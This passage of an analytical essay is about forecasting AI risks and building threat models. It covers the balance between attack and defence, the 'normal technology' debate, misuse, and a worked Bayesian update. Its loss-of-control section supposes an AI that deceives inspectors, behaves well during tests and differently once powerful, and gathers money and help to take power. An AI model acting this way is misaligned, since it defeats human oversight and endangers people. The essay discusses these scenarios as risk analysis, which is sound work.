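Another reader thought Armstrong had confused technology with policy, arguing that people could have built cities on the Moon before 2000 and chose not to. The distinction is sound and matches the difference between capability and effect forecasts, though the example is doubtful because nobody has shown that people could live on the Moon for long. The reader concluded that policy is so hard to predict that planners should assume the worst. British planners assumed the worst when they planned hospital beds, and sick people suffered as a result.

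The objection most relevant to AI is that intelligent agents look for lucky breaks and exploit them. Someone who had watched a billion years of evolution might have expected the first humans to achieve less than their intelligence seemed to allow, and would have been badly wrong. Surprises should therefore widen a forecast in both directions. A faster takeover than expected makes little difference, because an AI that takes over in five minutes is no worse than one that takes an hour. But good luck could also let a less capable AI begin a takeover, so the danger could arrive sooner.

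Results so far are mixed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came years before most forecasters expected it, but when Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method, they achieved little of the gain that the human method did. The AI models therefore had some difficulty with the step that matters most to the self-improvement threat model, although the evidence comes from a single task.

Others reject any use of historical errors. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that many people have wrongly thought they could fly. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, instead of studying the physics, would have lost money. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, say that using the past to dismiss AI risk "stands on shaky ground", but they also argue from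 history, saying that much of today's AI would have seemed impossible a generation ago.

The Wright brothers' success is a good reason to examine a technology's mechanism when it is well understood. Aeroplanes obey known physics, but nobody can calculate how a society will respond to a new technology, so past cases are more useful for forecasting its effects. MIRI also argues that people lose very little by preparing early if the danger turns out to be easy to avert. That holds for research, but not for disruptive measures such as the emptying of hospitals.

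### Does the balance between attack and defence change?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a broader claim than Armstrong's, arguing that new technology rarely changes the balance between attack and defence. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the world. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-term trend.

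Tabarrok suggests that the balance between offense and defense is stable because every attacker also has to defend. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers must protect their own computers. He expects AI to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but not by letting small groups destroy countries.

Critics answer that technology has often favoured one side. Cannon made castles obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War until tanks helped attackers. Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, because weapons also affect whether governments fight at all. The argument that attackers must also defend themselves applies poorly to a terrorist with nothing to protect. Explosives and rapid-fire guns let one person kill far more people than before, even if the balance between states has stayed the same.

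Better tools for both sides can also help one side more. Suppose that attackers and defenders each search a share $x$ of a large program for flaws, independently of each other, and that defenders repair at once whatever they find. The share of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is

$$x(1-x)$$

If each side can search 1 percent of the program, attackers end up with about 1 percent of the flaws. If better tools let each side search half of it, attackers get 25 percent. If each side can search 90 percent, attackers get 9 percent, and if each can search all of it, they get none. Equal progress therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. In practice, defenders also take time to install repairs, and a delay that hardly mattered against human hackers may matter a great deal against faster machines.

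The history of weapons supports a weaker version of Tabarrok's claim. The balance between attackers and defenders does shift, but defenders often restore it. Soldiers had wet pads within weeks of the first chlorine attack at Ypres, and convoys reduced shipping losses within months. Threat models therefore need to estimate how much harm attackers can do before defenders catch up. The harm from a wave of fraud may be tolerable, but an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people in that time.

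### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power barely improved factories' productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until owners rearranged their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

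They also think that people can keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns. Companies would have to see an AI system succeed at less important work before trusting it with more important work, so a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, for example, would never get a more responsible job.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today, and one survey found that 76 percent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Because AI is so general, people can use it in their work without rebuilding anything. AI companies adopt their own models fastest, and the project expects them to automate AI research and set off rapid self-improvement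 within two to ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures measure access or occasional use. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. The two surveys asked different questions, so both may be right. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that an AI cannot remove outside obstacles, such as regulation or the need for experiments on people, by improving its own design. But they concede that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

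The slow growth of driverless cars and the continued demand for radiologists support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy. Small drones are the clearest exception among the weapons, because Ukraine went from thousands of drones a year to millions in about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, so drones don't refute it, but they show how quickly a technology can spread when its users are at war and need it urgently.

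### Misuse

The pace of adoption matters less when people use AI to do harm. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), discussing whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, largely accepted the argument about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They agree that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and say their argument about misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence.

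Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the balance between attackers and defenders has failed before. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had a large advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Defenders recovered with better software, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could upset the balance again and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

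Nearly all the historical causes of error apply to misuse, because the attackers are people who have motives, can fear punishment, and need victims whose defences fail. A modeller can overestimate the threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks by extrapolating from one spectacular attack, assuming that everyone who could attack will, or ignoring software updates. The modeller can also underestimate it by assuming that attackers will remain few and slow.

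Narayanan and Kapoor prefer strengthening defences to restricting AI models. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they think restrictions would delay attackers by a few months at most. They recommend defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. This is good advice, but a few months can be valuable if defenders use them, as Britain did when it organised its first ocean convoys in about that time.

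### Loss of control

*Loss of control* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can't stop it. The comparison with weapons is much weaker here, because chlorine gas and bombs had no goals and could not seek out gaps in defences or deceive inspectors. An AI with goals of its own might behave well during tests and change its behaviour once it had more power.

The AI Futures Project compares this to the difference between ordinary crime and espionage. A good password protects most people from criminals, but it does not stop an intelligence agency with a state's resources. Intelligence agencies therefore care about the loyalty of their own staff as well as the security of their computers. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI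 systems to help. This argument is persuasive for models that people can still outwit or shut down, but much less so for a model that understands the tests better than the people who designed them.

Militaries developed gas masks and convoys after the first attacks, but this way of learning may also fail with AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that if people switched on a superintelligent AI before they knew how to give it safe goals, they could never regain control or change its goals. If this view is right, a threat model can't rely on countermeasures invented after the first disaster.

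Forecasts about AI could repeat some of these errors. A claim that AI could never escape control may be true only of current systems, as Rutherford's remark was true only of one method. Forecasts that extend today's rate of progress in a straight line may again be too low. Forecasters also have even fewer real incidents to work from than the Air Staff, which had sixteen night raids. An AI's ability to do harm does not show that it would try, just as a reactor did not show that Sweden wanted a bomb. But analysts could learn Sweden's intentions from diplomats and agents, while researchers have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour, written reasoning and internal workings.

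Armstrong's friction would affect the AI as well as the forecaster. To take power, the AI would need computers, money and probably human help, and people would resist. This is a reason to doubt any scenario in which every step goes smoothly. But if nobody noticed its failures, the AI could keep trying, and it might need to succeed only once.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, which depends on events that nobody can foresee. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear forecasters also disagree widely, in one case by a factor of ten, and that facts we don't yet have could settle either question. It also points out that in early March 2020, some people doubted that Covid-19 would become a pandemic because most such fears come to nothing. The two kinds of risk do seem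 to differ only in degree. If research could settle whether a risk exists, that is a good reason to fund the research, but not to assume in the meantime that the risk is zero.

Threat models should treat misuse and loss of control separately, because policies that reduce one can worsen the other, and a single score for "AI risk" would hide that conflict. For example, making powerful models widely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but it also makes a dangerous model harder to withdraw.

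### Writing a threat model

A threat model is easier to correct if each step has its own estimate, because a critic can then accept the estimated number of attackers and dispute the estimated damage. If steps depend on each other, the modeller should say so and estimate them together.

A modeller should report the central estimate beside the worst case, as was done at Los Alamos but not in the British casualty figures. The worst case should be chosen for the final total rather than for each step, so that cautious assumptions do not compound.

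Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to construct scenarios rather than build plans around one precise estimate. They note that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. That approach works for deciding whether to have a plan, but governments still need some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on it or how many hospital beds to keep empty.

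Forecasts also need two dates, the date they were made and the date they fall due. Expert opinion about AI changes quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A threat model that quotes such a figure without the survey's date may mislead readers within a year.

Modellers should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. The right trigger depends on the harm. A government can wait for job losses before it adjusts training programmes, but if a harm is irreversible, the trigger has to be an AI capability that appears before the harm occurs.

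A forecaster using this form might write in December 2026 that attackers will probably shut down ten American water systems for at least a day in 2027, and that utilities should prepare for forty. The forecaster might add that five shutdowns by the end of March would double the central estimate. These numbers are invented, but events could prove a real forecast like this wrong within months. It would also help to say how much a measure such as paying for repairs at small utilities would lower the estimate. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show what difference a decision would make.

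### Updating one estimate

The laboratory trial of 2025 provides real numbers for an update. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, and 12 percent of those without it. The expected uplift was therefore 15 percentage points. Suppose that a modeller gives each forecast as much weight as 20 observed participants. In the trial, 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded, and 5 of 76 without it. The new estimates are

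$$\frac{20 \times 0.27 + 4}{20 + 77} \approx 9.7\% \qquad \frac{20 \times 0.12 + 5}{20 + 76} \approx 7.7\%$$

The expected uplift falls from 15 points to 2. If the modeller defines the worst case as a success rate with only a 5 percent chance of being exceeded, the worst case also falls from about 44 percent of AI users to about 15 percent.

The weight of 20 participants is a judgment. A modeller who trusted the forecasters more and gave them a weight of 100 would still expect 17.5 percent of AI users to succeed. The weight is best recorded before the results arrive, so that nobody can choose it afterwards to protect the original forecast.

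The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it is weaker evidence about newer ones. A modeller can allow for this by counting each AI user in the trial as half a participant, which raises the estimate for AI users to about 13 percent and the uplift to about 5 points. If a new trial of the same size then found that 19 of 77 people succeeded with current models, adding that result at full weight would raise the estimate to about 19 percent.
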